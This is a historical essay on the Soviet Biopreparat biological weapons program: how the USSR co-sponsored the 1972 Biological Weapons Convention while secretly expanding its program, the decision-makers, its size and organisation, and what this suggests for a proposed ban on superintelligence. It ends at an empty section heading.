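# The Soviet Biopreparat program: how a sponsor of the biological weapons ban secretly broke it, and what that suggests about a ban on superintelligence

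## The 1972 ban on biological weapons and its three sponsors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and became one of its three depositaries, alongside the United States and the United Kingdom. It also secretly ran the largest known biological weapons program, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the decision to expand that program massively to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet government signed the ban.

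Some researchers and politicians now want governments to renounce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. If the great powers did so publicly, would they keep the promise in private? A great power here means a state strong enough that others cannot easily punish it for breaking a rule, so its own reasons for keeping a promise matter more than their threats. The Soviet case is useful evidence because defectors and Communist Party documents later exposed much of what Moscow had kept secret, so outsiders can now compare what it promised with what it did.

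The answer depends partly on whether a ban creates an ordinary norm or a taboo. A norm is a shared standard of how states ought to behave. A taboo is a norm so strong that people consider breaking it unthinkable and don't weigh the advantages and disadvantages. The preamble of the BWC uses the language of taboo, calling the use of disease as a weapon "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". But the governments that negotiated the treaty gave a good deal of thought to the advantages and disadvantages.

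### What the law allowed before 1972

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin prepared for hostile use, together with its means of delivery. The organism might be the anthrax bacterium, the plague bacterium or the smallpox virus. A toxin, such as botulinum, acts like a chemical, but living things ordinarily produce it. Delivery usually means using an aircraft spray tank or small bombs to release the agent into the air for people to breathe. Much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, as with a fermenter that can grow bacteria for either vaccines or bombs.

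The earlier Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods", but did not restrict research, production or stockpiling. *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (Suresh, 2025) recounts that Japan signed the Protocol and by 1932 had set up Unit 731 in Manchuria, which turned anthrax and plague into weapons. The Soviet Union ratified the Protocol in 1928 and began an offensive program the same year. According to *Russia Biological Overview*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Moscow declared that its obligations under the Protocol depended on what other parties did, and read it as a promise not to use such weapons first. On that reading, a state could lawfully build biological weapons and keep them for retaliation. The BWC's central purpose was to close this gap by banning the weapons themselves.

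### From a British proposal to a Soviet-American text

Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Fred Mulley, the minister responsible for disarmament, argued from July 1968 that international opinion was clearer about biological weapons, so they could be banned first. On 10 July 1969 he presented a full draft of the ban to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where the superpowers and a group of other states negotiated arms control. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological arms control, reprints the draft. A week before Mulley presented it, the head of the US delegation, James Leonard, had told the same committee that his government was not sure whether it wanted a separate measure.

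The US answer came from a policy review that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had requested that year. The U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists the papers the review generated. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon unconditionally renounced all methods of biological warfare. He confined US work to defensive research such as immunisation, ordered a plan to dispose of the stocks, and backed the aims of the British draft. In February 1970 the White House extended the renunciation to toxins. The military destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972, but officials in Moscow doubted that the program had ended.

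Nixon's reasons were largely strategic. Cross and Klotz recount in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention* that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson toured the anthrax fermenters at Fort Detrick in Maryland and asked why the United States made anthrax. His guide replied that it was a lot cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop, because a country that already had megaton bombs gained nothing by pioneering a form of mass killing that almost anyone could afford. Henry Kissinger, a former colleague who had become Nixon's national security adviser, carried Meselson's reports to the president. Nixon also spoke of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" (quoted in Suresh). The United States therefore gave up a weapon for which it saw little use, before any treaty required it to.

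The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate ban on biological weapons. On 19 September 1969, it and its allies proposed a single convention covering both chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet representative argued that the Geneva Protocol had dealt with the two together, and warned that splitting them might intensify the chemical arms race. Many non-aligned states agreed. According to the treaty history that accompanies the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, the United States replied that armies had fought with chemical weapons and kept them as a deterrent, and that many states would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. Biological weapons raised "less intractable problems". The United States was arguing for taking the easier case first, and it assumed that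 states could do without strong assurances about a weapon of doubtful value.

After a year of fruitless talks, the Soviet delegation submitted a draft on 30 March 1971 that was limited to biological weapons and toxins. In *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, written the same day, Guhin told Kissinger that the draft looked very similar to the British text. He connected the change to the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had still not ratified, because the Soviet ambassador had hinted earlier that Moscow could shift its position once Washington did so. (President Ford signed the ratification only in January 1975.) Secretary of State William Rogers advised Nixon that the Soviets had turned from propaganda to serious negotiation. Suresh, writing with hindsight, says the Soviet government came to support the ban without intending to comply. The American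 papers don't establish what Soviet leaders intended that March, but they do show that Washington readily took a change of negotiating position as a sign of good faith.

The superpowers then wrote the treaty between them. The US and Soviet delegates, who co-chaired the Geneva committee, submitted separate but identical texts on 5 August 1971, as they had done for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The British government was not pleased with what they had made of its proposal. CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* lists a *Financial Times* headline of 6 August reporting that Britain had refused to sponsor the draft, and a *New York Times* headline of 11 August reporting that Britain and Canada were proposing changes.

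### What fell out of the British draft

The superpowers' text was narrower than Mulley's in some places and wider in others.

| | British draft, July 1969 | Treaty, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Express ban | No operative ban; the preamble condemns use, and the Geneva Protocol still applies |
| Research aimed at production | Express ban | No express ban, though the treaty forbids states to "develop" the weapons |
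| Toxins | No mention | Ban |
| Complaint that a state has used the weapons | The UN Secretary-General investigates without delay | The Security Council decides whether to investigate |
| Complaint that a state is making them | The Security Council decides whether to investigate | The Security Council decides whether to investigate |
| Routine on-site inspection | None | None |

The last row contradicts a common account, given by Leitenberg among others, that the US-Soviet text deleted on-site verification from the British draft. The draft of July 1969 had very little verification, or means for parties to check that others were keeping the agreement. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Henry Kissinger told Nixon in the spring of 1971 that neither the British nor the Soviet text provided for on-site verification. British officials had decided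 early on that a verification system was not possible, and that an unverified ban was better than none. When a member of Parliament asked whether action could come before a complaint, Mulley answered that it was extremely difficult to see how an investigation could begin before one (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 July 1969 vol 787 cc1230-1*, 1969).

The superpowers did remove the draft's closest equivalent to inspection. Under Mulley's plan, a state that believed it was under biological attack could have complained directly to the Secretary-General. The Security Council would have passed a resolution in advance instructing him to investigate such complaints at once, so that no member could block an inquiry after the event. Removing this provision was a real loss, but it has little bearing on what the Soviet Union did later, because the plan provided automatic investigation only when a state reported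 an attack. A state that suspected a hidden factory would still have needed the Security Council's consent for an investigation.

Both superpowers had reasons to avoid stronger verification. Kissinger reported that all the US agencies thought inspection could not work without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". They judged a complaints procedure adequate because the weapons had "questionable utility". Even without inspections, a treaty would commit other countries to a policy that the United States had already adopted alone. Soviet officials feared that inspectors would be American spies, Suresh writes. Cross and Klotz note that US officials doubted Moscow would accept any inspection. Some non-aligned governments wanted strict verification but did not get it.

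The weak point in the American reasoning is the inference that because biological weapons were of little use, nobody had much reason to cheat and checking mattered less. The agencies were judging what the weapons were worth to the United States, which already had bombers, missiles and nuclear warheads. They had no comparable knowledge of what Soviet generals and biologists thought the weapons were worth, or might be worth once genetics had improved them.

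The reasons for dropping the research ban are less well documented. Suresh writes that the United States resisted limits on its biodefence work, and a research clause would have interfered with that work, because designing a vaccine against a weapon requires studying the weapon. The omission also suited Moscow, whatever its motive. Laboratory work on more dangerous pathogens became a large part of the program that the Soviet leadership approved later that year, and without a research clause Soviet officials could more easily call such work legitimate. An unverified research ban would hardly have stopped them, since they later broke the ban on production.

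Britain eventually gave way. Joseph Godber, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the text was "the best available compromise in the circumstances" and that reopening it could put the whole treaty at risk (Hansard, *HC Deb 19 November 1971 vol 826 cc232-3W*, 1971).

### What the treaty forbids, and who judges a breach

Article I obliges each party "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes. The same ban covers the agents and toxins themselves when they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which under the treaty include preventing disease and "protective" work.

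The drafters made legality depend on purpose, with type and quantity as the evidence, instead of listing forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but there is no peaceful reason to produce tons of it. This test covers organisms nobody had thought of in 1972, including engineered ones, but purpose is not visible from outside. One of two identical buildings with identical fermenters can be legal and the other illegal, and a government that wants to hide the difference needs only a believable civilian or defensive story. The word "protective", which was not in the British draft, made more of these stories believable.

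Article V commits the parties to consult and cooperate, directly or through the United Nations, if one suspects another of a violation. It creates no inspection body and does not require any party to open its facilities to inspection. Later attempts to add verification failed. Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council with "all possible evidence", and every party promises to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

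The treaty's three sponsors, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, were all permanent members of the Security Council, so each could have vetoed an investigation of itself. An accuser would also have had to present its evidence to the whole Council, including the accused. Cross and Klotz suggest that governments have kept compliance disputes outside the treaty's procedures partly because using them would expose sensitive intelligence to too many people.

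Russia, which inherited the Soviet seat, invoked both articles in 2022 to pursue allegations against Ukraine and the United States. As Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) recounts, it convened a formal consultative meeting in September, where the parties reached no consensus on whether the allegations had merit, and took a complaint to the Security Council in October. The United States, like Russia, held a veto there.

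A state that wanted biological weapons had a lawful way to leave the treaty. Article XIII, a provision the Americans had planned to propose, lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Soviet Union never used it. Withdrawing would have revealed the program to the world, while staying in carried little risk because nobody had the right to inspect. Leonard, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement".

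On 16 December 1971 the UN General Assembly commended the convention by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls were inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the talks, later called the treaty a "sham". The convention opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 10 April 1972. It names its three sponsors as depositaries, the states that hold the official texts and record who has joined. It could take effect only once 22 governments, including all three sponsors, had ratified it, which happened on 26 March 1975.

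Article II then gave every party nine months to destroy its stocks or convert them to peaceful use. In January 1976 the heads of all US federal departments and agencies certified to the president that they were in full compliance. The Soviet government declared that it had no biological weapons and therefore nothing to destroy.

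## Why Moscow signed the ban and expanded its program

Any account of why Moscow signed the ban and expanded its program is a reconstruction. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that every contemporary document on the offensive program remains classified, and that the officers who ran it have spoken of it only to deny it. Most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat scientists who defected or who talked after the Soviet Union collapsed. Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed a number of them for their 2012 history, but none had the clearance to know what the leaders said to one another. The evidence is therefore firmer on who pushed for the program than on what the leaders expected from it.

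### A program that generals considered closing

Soviet interest in germ weapons grew out of the Red Army's work on poison gas. In 1928 Yakov Fishman, who ran the army's chemical agency, reported that a small Moscow laboratory had shown that biological warfare was feasible, and the Revolutionary Military Council secretly ordered both an offensive and a defensive program. Leitenberg points out that no other country had such a program at the time, and that neither Germany nor the United States was then an enemy. This history weakens the later claim by Soviet officials that their work was a response to American work.

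Foreign examples influenced the Soviet program after 1945. The Red Army captured staff of Japan's Unit 731, and Soviet officials studied the publications of Theodor Rosebury, an American scientist who had worked on the wartime US program. Some of the scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed thought Rosebury's writings were the main reason the Soviet government strengthened its program in the 1950s. By the end of the 1960s, the Soviet military had turned anthrax, plague, tularemia, smallpox and several other diseases into weapons.

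But by then the program was stagnating. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked for Biopreparat, recalled that the program was so unproductive that the military command considered ending it. Many senior officers believed that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by Stalin and then Khrushchev, had suppressed genetics for a generation. The government dropped Lysenko's theories after Khrushchev fell in 1964, but some of Lysenko's followers still ran laboratories, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology.

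The sceptical generals argued that a nuclear power has little need of biological weapons. Nixon had accepted much the same argument in 1969, when the biologist Matthew Meselson helped to end the American program. Zilinskas suggests that the American renunciation may even have strengthened the generals' position. It is quite possible that the Soviet program would have dwindled without any treaty, but a chemist who could talk to Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader, helped to rescue it.

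### The chemist and the general

Yuri Ovchinnikov, who studied proteins, rose unusually fast in both science and politics. He joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. In the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He also advised the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated arms production. Soviet scientists depended on the party for money and appointments, so anyone who wanted a new field of research needed a powerful patron and an argument the patron cared about.

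Ovchinnikov appealed to national defence. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected in 1989, Ovchinnikov sent a memorandum to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. He argued that new biotechnology could solve the scientific problems of biological weapons, and that the state would have to commit large resources to it for a long time. He reportedly modelled the memorandum on one from 1938 in which a physicist had urged Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons. Pasechnik never read Ovchinnikov's memorandum but heard the gist from friends in the Academy. He felt certain that the Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, had supported it.

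If Pasechnik's date is right, Ovchinnikov was proposing a weapons program based on techniques that Western scientists were still inventing. In 1968, the Swiss microbiologist Werner Arber had discovered enzymes that cut DNA, but Paul Berg's American laboratory did not publish the first experiments joining DNA from different sources until 1972.

Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief in 1988, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) that the generals took some persuading. They wanted weapons that would "fire, explode, blast", and few of them knew how much biological work the country was already doing. Ovchinnikov answered that it was dangerous to be behind the West in anything, and he gave Brezhnev and his aides private lectures on genetics. Alibek joined the program only in 1975, so he too was repeating what others had told him. But Ovchinnikov confirmed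 part of the story in 1985, when he told the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg that he had won Brezhnev's personal support for modernising Soviet biology. The benefits Lederberg noted down were to medicine and agriculture.

Ovchinnikov also needed a military ally and found one in Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a physician who had run the army's medical service during the Second World War, served Stalin as health minister, and directed the biological program for the General Staff since the 1950s. Domaradskij called him "our apologist for biological warfare". Smirnov was defending a failing program against colleagues who wanted to close it, and he could use genetics to excuse its past failures and promise better results. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told the doubters that the Americans had lied about closing their own program and had moved it into universities and private companies.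 This is an inference from Smirnov's interests, since no record of his arguments is available.

### Who decided, and when

The party leadership had formal authority over weapons decisions, but Brezhnev's Politburo left them to the Ministry of Defence and its General Staff. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, a former General Staff officer, told American interviewers in the early 1990s that Brezhnev trembled during exercises when he had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that he gave his defence minister carte blanche to say what forces the country needed. Zilinskas infers from this that the General Staff made the real decision about genetic engineering for war, although elsewhere in the same paper he attributes it to the Politburo. Both could be roughly true. Soviet officials used the phrase "there is an opinion" when the leader had made his wishes known and they were expected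 to carry them out without question. Brezhnev could have approved the general idea in this way, and the General Staff could have chosen the weapons.

Hardly anyone was in a position to object. The program was more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal, and probably only a few people even in the General Staff knew that an expansion was under discussion. The Military-Industrial Commission, which later became essential to the program, may have had no say in the original decision. The interviews that Danilevich and other former planners gave about Soviet strategy in the early 1990s fill two volumes, neither of which contains the words "biology" or "biological".

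The leaders carried out their decision through a series of decrees, whose dates are partly uncertain. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, which draws on interviews with more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists, gives a sequence that overlaps with Zilinskas's.

| Date | Reported step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | A secret decree starts the modern program and gives priority to military biotechnology | Zilinskas; Smithson |
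| 1972 | The Council of Ministers sets up a secret council to supervise the work | Smithson |
| 1973 | The Defence Ministry and Central Committee create the 15th Directorate, a new military body to run the program | Zilinskas |
| 1973 | A joint decree of party and government creates Biopreparat | Smithson |
| 1974 | A further decree promotes biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry | Zilinskas |

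Alibek and Handelman date the start later, to Ovchinnikov's appeal to the Defence Ministry in 1972 and Brezhnev's secret decree in 1973. Zilinskas believes the 1971 decree already ordered the creation of Biopreparat. In a 2013 interview, the director of Ovchinnikov's old institute praised him for winning three decrees on what the director called biosecurity, and dated them to 1973, 1981 and 1985. He did not mention one from 1971. Perhaps the leaders approved the program in 1971 and spent two years setting up the organisations to run it. That would explain most of the disagreement, but nobody can check this without access to the Russian archives.

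The date the leaders approved the expansion affects how calculated the violation looks. If they approved it in 1971, they had already decided to break the BWC when they signed it in April 1972. If they approved it in 1973, they signed while keeping an older program, then enlarged it before the treaty took effect in 1975. Either way, the Soviet Union had committed itself to the weapons before it ratified the ban.

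### What the scientists and the generals wanted

There is good evidence that Ovchinnikov wanted to rebuild Soviet biology and saw weapons as the way to pay for it. Former weapons scientists agreed almost unanimously that he did more than anyone to win the leaders' support, and several said he had no personal interest in the weapons. In a possibly apocryphal remark, he said the Central Committee would give no money for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012), a historian's notes on a talk by Leitenberg, records the same explanation, that the biologists hoped for a quick recovery from the Lysenko years. The 1974 decree fits this account, since it helped bring the new techniques to civilian laboratories.

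The scientists' wish to do genetics explains why they proposed the program better than why the state accepted it. It can account for well-equipped institutes, but not for the factories. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight mobilisation plants, which did civilian work in peacetime and stood ready to make weapons on order. Together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year. Somebody in the military wanted usable weapons in large quantities. The witnesses are also mostly scientists, who knew their colleagues' motives better than the generals' and might prefer to remember the program as a way to get research grants.

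Fear of American technology gave the generals their own reason to listen. Former Soviet officials described their weapons research in this period as mostly "reactive and imitative", and the Soviet Union was far behind in biology. In November 1970 *Military Review*, a US Army journal, published "Ethnic Weapons", an article by the physician Carl Larson about agents that might harm only populations with no natural resistance to them. In the Soviet Union, an article like that in an official journal would nearly always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea, so Soviet readers could easily have mistaken one doctor's speculation for a Pentagon plan.

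Zilinskas has no doubt that Larson's article reached Smirnov, though he cites no record of it. He is equally sure that Smirnov was reached by a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals accused the Pentagon of having developed antibiotic-resistant plague. The 1977 article can't have influenced a decision made six years earlier, and at most suggests what Soviet officers had been telling one another.

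The Soviets could fear American biotechnology without believing that the Americans were cheating. A general could accept that the United States had really closed its weapons laboratories and still worry that it would reopen them in ten years with much better biology.

Moscow may also have seen a chance to get ahead while the United States was not developing biological weapons. Other governments would have no vaccines or drugs against new agents they didn't know about. The General Staff thought the overall balance of power favoured the United States in the early 1970s, and supporters of the program could argue that a secret weapon would help to correct it. Smithson reports that Yuri Kalinin, who directed Biopreparat, described biological weapons as a surprise advantage that cost pennies on the dollar compared with other arms.

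The Soviet military never seems to have had a good way of using the weapons against the United States, which is a problem for this explanation. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a plan to follow nuclear strikes on American cities with plagues that would kill the survivors. Zilinskas outlines a similar scenario, but it is based partly on educated guesses by scientists who had never seen a war plan. The known delivery systems, spray tanks for medium bombers and small bombs dropped from aircraft, could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. Alibek and Handelman write that the military prepared to put anthrax on long-range SS-18 missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that it ever had such a warhead.

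This is evidence that the program gave Moscow no real advantage over the United States, but weaker evidence that Moscow didn't hope for one in 1971. Wellerstein suggests that the planners may have assumed they would work out delivery later. He also considers whether the program was an out-of-control bureaucracy, with scientists and generals protecting their funding, but finds that hard to believe as a full explanation. Bureaucratic self-interest does help explain why nobody stopped the program when the missile work failed, because by then thousands of people's jobs depended on it.

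China was a target within the Soviet military's reach. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border in 1969, and Danilevich recalled that in those years the General Staff ran three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. A significant proportion of the scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed named China as the intended target, reasoning that its population was too large for nuclear weapons alone. According to Wellerstein, Leitenberg said at the 2012 talk that he doubted the Soviets had planned to use the weapons on China. But two years later he told Congress that China and Europe must have been the targets because the weapons could reach them.

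The timing fits the China explanation well, but the evidence is again what scientists heard from military colleagues. Contagious agents would also have been reckless to use against a neighbour, since smallpox could have spread from China to Afghanistan, Pakistan and other nearby countries where many people were unvaccinated. The border conflict probably made the generals more willing to consider new weapons, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

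### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

The United States gave the Soviet Union a false reason to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. They used double agents, who appeared to be spying for Moscow but were working for Washington. Wellerstein writes that the Soviets had observed an American test near Johnston Island in the Pacific, and a double agent misinformed them about which pathogen it had involved.

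After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the operation's organisers went further and used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. According to Leitenberg, other US government agencies knew nothing about this. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of it only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year, before the superpowers had agreed on the text of the treaty.

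Leitenberg calls the initiative "incomprehensibly foolish", with good reason. Nixon's renunciation could reassure Moscow only if Moscow believed it. For about a year and a half, one part of the American government told Soviet intelligence that the president's promise was a lie while the rest tried to build a treaty on it. This would have made it harder for any Soviet officer to argue for closing the biological program. The United States also had no good way to undo the damage, since Wellerstein doubts that anyone would have believed an American statement that the earlier intelligence was invented.

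The deception may also have had an effect before 1969. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff 2000), named for the double agent Dmitri Polyakov and quoted by Zilinskas, describes a top-secret Soviet decree of August 1967. In it the leadership reviewed evidence of an extensive American chemical and biological program and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. Garthoff could find only an index entry for the decree because the file itself was closed. By then the FBI and the Army had been supplying Moscow with false information for two years, but the leadership did not need it to reach its conclusion, because the United States really did have such a program.

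Even so, Leitenberg doubts that the operation affected the decision to violate the treaty, based on his interviews with former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior weapons scientists. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 contain no reference to the operation. He adds that Soviet intelligence never found any secret American program in the two decades after 1971.

The later papers don't mention the false messages, but this is weak evidence that the messages had no effect, since the papers date from fifteen years or more after the decision. The scientists he interviewed had no access to the leaders' deliberations. The messages arrived just as Ovchinnikov was writing his memorandum and Smirnov was trying to win over the doubters, so they could have helped Smirnov without leaving any trace in the surviving testimony.

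The failure to find an American program is more persuasive. If Soviet leaders had expanded their program mainly because they thought the Americans were cheating, twenty years of fruitless searching should have made them reconsider, but they kept building. Leitenberg is therefore probably right that the deception did not cause the violation, though it may well have made the expansion easier to argue for.

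The KGB's briefings to scientists did not necessarily reflect what Soviet leaders believed. All the former scientists from secret laboratories whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended briefings where KGB officers said that the United States was developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism. Smithson found that scientists at one level of clearance were told that their work was a defence against an aggressive American program, and only those with higher clearance learned that it was offensive. The KGB wanted the scientists to keep working, so it had an obvious reason to make these claims whether or not they were true.

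Accounts conflict on whether Soviet leaders believed the Americans were cheating. Wellerstein reports that the Soviets were completely convinced of it, because they would have cheated in the Americans' position. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and military intelligence must have known from raw reports that the American program had ended, but did not necessarily tell the generals and politicians. Military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength, which helped the generals get money for new weapons. So some of the people who approved the program may have believed the Americans were cheating while their own intelligence chiefs knew they were not.

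Opening the archives might not settle this. The 1990 papers that Hoffman (2010) published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* include a misleading account of the program that a Politburo member wrote for the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. If officials misled Brezhnev in the same way in 1971, their memoranda would not necessarily show what they thought.

Washington tried to show Moscow that the American biological weapons program was over. In August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons facilities that the US government was turning into cancer research laboratories. Petrovsky later complained of the visit's "superficiality". Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that the conversion had hardly begun and that the building looked much as the Army had left it. He wondered whether the visitors suspected that the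 weapons work was still going on.

The visit took place four months after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, so it cannot explain a decision made in 1971. A better visit might have led Moscow to reconsider, but an empty laboratory could not prove that the work had not moved elsewhere, as Soviet officials said they suspected. The US Army later told Congress that its old program had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 companies, so the suspicion had some basis. Soviet officials were also about to put weapons research into civilian institutes themselves, which would have made it easy to imagine the Americans doing the same.

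### Why sign a treaty it did not mean to keep?

None of these motives required the Soviet Union to sign the ban. It could have stayed out and kept its weapons legally, as it had under the Geneva Protocol. No available document shows that anyone in Moscow compared the two options. Many of the officials who worked on the treaty may not have known the program existed, because so few people were cleared to know about it.

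Signing had few drawbacks for Moscow, though, and it helped Brezhnev pursue détente, a relaxation of tension with the West. He held a summit with Nixon a month after the signing. In 1971 he reportedly told the Politburo that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while", because they needed Western credits and technology, while continuing large military programs that would produce results by the mid-1980s. Zilinskas takes the quotation from an American account of Soviet technology theft, so it deserves some caution. If it is genuine, the treaty and the weapons program were parts of one policy. The program may also have helped Brezhnev at home by showing critics of détente that he had not gone soft.

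The ban had no inspections, so Soviet leaders had good reason to expect that they could keep the program secret. A secret weapon can't deter anyone, so the new arsenal would have had military value only if the Soviet Union used it. The ban would have helped in such an attack, because governments that trusted it had less reason to stockpile vaccines or prepare for engineered diseases. Zilinskas considers the chance to surprise an unprepared enemy crucial to the military case for the program.

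## How the program was organised and hidden, and what it produced

The military case for the program depended on surprise, so the Soviet Union had to build dozens of laboratories and factories while hiding their purpose from other governments. It divided the work among several ministries, put most of it in institutes that looked civilian, and told most employees only part of the truth. This secrecy still makes it hard to establish basic facts about the program, including how many people worked in it.

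### From the Politburo to the laboratories

One member of the Politburo oversaw the whole arms industry, including biological weapons. In Gorbachev's later years this was Lev Zaikov, whose misleading account of the program Hoffman published. The general secretary received briefings and approved the most important orders. Smithson, relying partly on Alibek and Handelman, reports that in the winter of 1987 Gorbachev signed a five-year plan, costing about a billion dollars, to develop new agents and build more production facilities. Hoffman, who worked from Central Committee papers, considers it unclear what part Gorbachev played in the program before May 1990.

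Below the Politburo, the Military-Industrial Commission followed every Soviet weapon from building the factory to the finished product. It may have had no say in the original decision to expand the biological program, but Zilinskas concludes that the program could hardly have kept going without it. The secret council that the government had set up in 1972 directed the science. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) reports that the council brought together the Defence Ministry, the arms industry, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Brezhnev and his prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, approved its members.

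The army's 15th Directorate controlled the work most directly. It paid for Biopreparat, supplied most of its staff and supervised them. A lieutenant general headed Biopreparat, but on paper it belonged to a civilian agency, the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry.

The directorate also ran its own older military institutes. The one at Kirov had led the program since the 1950s, the one at Zagorsk studied viruses, and the one at Sverdlovsk produced agents in bulk. The institutes tested their weapons on animals on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. In the early 1970s smallpox escaped from one of these tests and started a fatal outbreak in the port of Aralsk.

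Biopreparat's leading institutes each had a speciality. Obolensk, near Moscow, worked on bacteria, and Vector, in Siberia, worked on viruses. An institute in Leningrad, which Vladimir Pasechnik directed until he defected, worked on biologically active molecules and on preparing agents for use. Another, at Lyubuchany, studied the immune system. These institutes did the newer, genetic part of the research, while the military institutes kept using older methods.

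The Ministry of Agriculture ran a separate program, codenamed Ekology, to develop weapons against livestock and crops. One of its institutes opened in 1958 at Gvardeyskiy in Kazakhstan. It was nominally a civilian agricultural research institute, but it stood inside a military settlement behind three security posts, and its director usually held a high military rank.

Sources disagree about how far the Ministry of Health was involved in weapons work. Its anti-plague institutes tracked outbreaks of dangerous diseases across the country. Smithson writes that the ministry told about a dozen research and anti-plague institutes to look for germs that might make useful weapons. Though they don't rule out some offensive work, Bozheyeva and colleagues describe the anti-plague institutes as mainly civilian and defensive, with no direct links to the weapons laboratories. The institute in Almaty, for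 example, received Soviet intelligence on foreign biological agents and prepared vaccines against them. Staff also moved between the anti-plague institutes and the weapons program. Igor Domaradskij had run two of the institutes before he helped found Biopreparat.

Other parts of the state supported the program. The Ministry of Trade covertly bought equipment and animals, the KGB obtained unusual strains from abroad, and the Ministry of Justice kept special courts, judges and lawyers for cases involving its people or sites.

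### How large it was

Writers often confuse the size of Biopreparat with the size of the whole program. Smithson gives figures for both.

| Body | Part in the program | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Research, development and production under civilian cover, at just under 40 facilities | 30,000 |
| 15th Directorate | Supervision of Biopreparat; military institutes and the island test site | 15,000 |
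| Ministry of Agriculture | Weapons against livestock and crops, at six facilities | 10,000 |
| Ministry of Health | Research on dangerous germs, at about a dozen institutes | No separate figure |
| Academy of Sciences | Research at five institutes | No separate figure |
| Whole program | 40–50 facilities | 65,000 |

The staff numbers are consistent with one another, since they leave about 10,000 people for the organisations that have no staff figure. But they are not independent, because Smithson took many of them from Alibek and Handelman.

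Biopreparat's facilities, the military institutes, and the agriculture, health and Academy sites add up to around 70, but Smithson and Leitenberg both give a total of 40 to 50 for the whole program. The lower total most likely leaves out places that did little or no weapons work. Some of Biopreparat's plants mainly made medicines, and the anti-plague institutes worked mostly on natural disease.

Only a small share of Biopreparat's employees had dangerous knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of its scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. A program this large also needed engineers, technicians, animal keepers, guards and production workers, most of whom had no reason to learn what the final product was.

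Even so, the program was enormous for its kind. Smithson estimates that Iraq's biological weapons program, which UN inspectors uncovered in the 1990s, employed about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians. A few hundred people can keep a secret by knowing and trusting one another, but the Soviet Union had to keep tens of thousands from finding out what they were working on, or from talking about it if they did.

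### A civilian story and a defensive one

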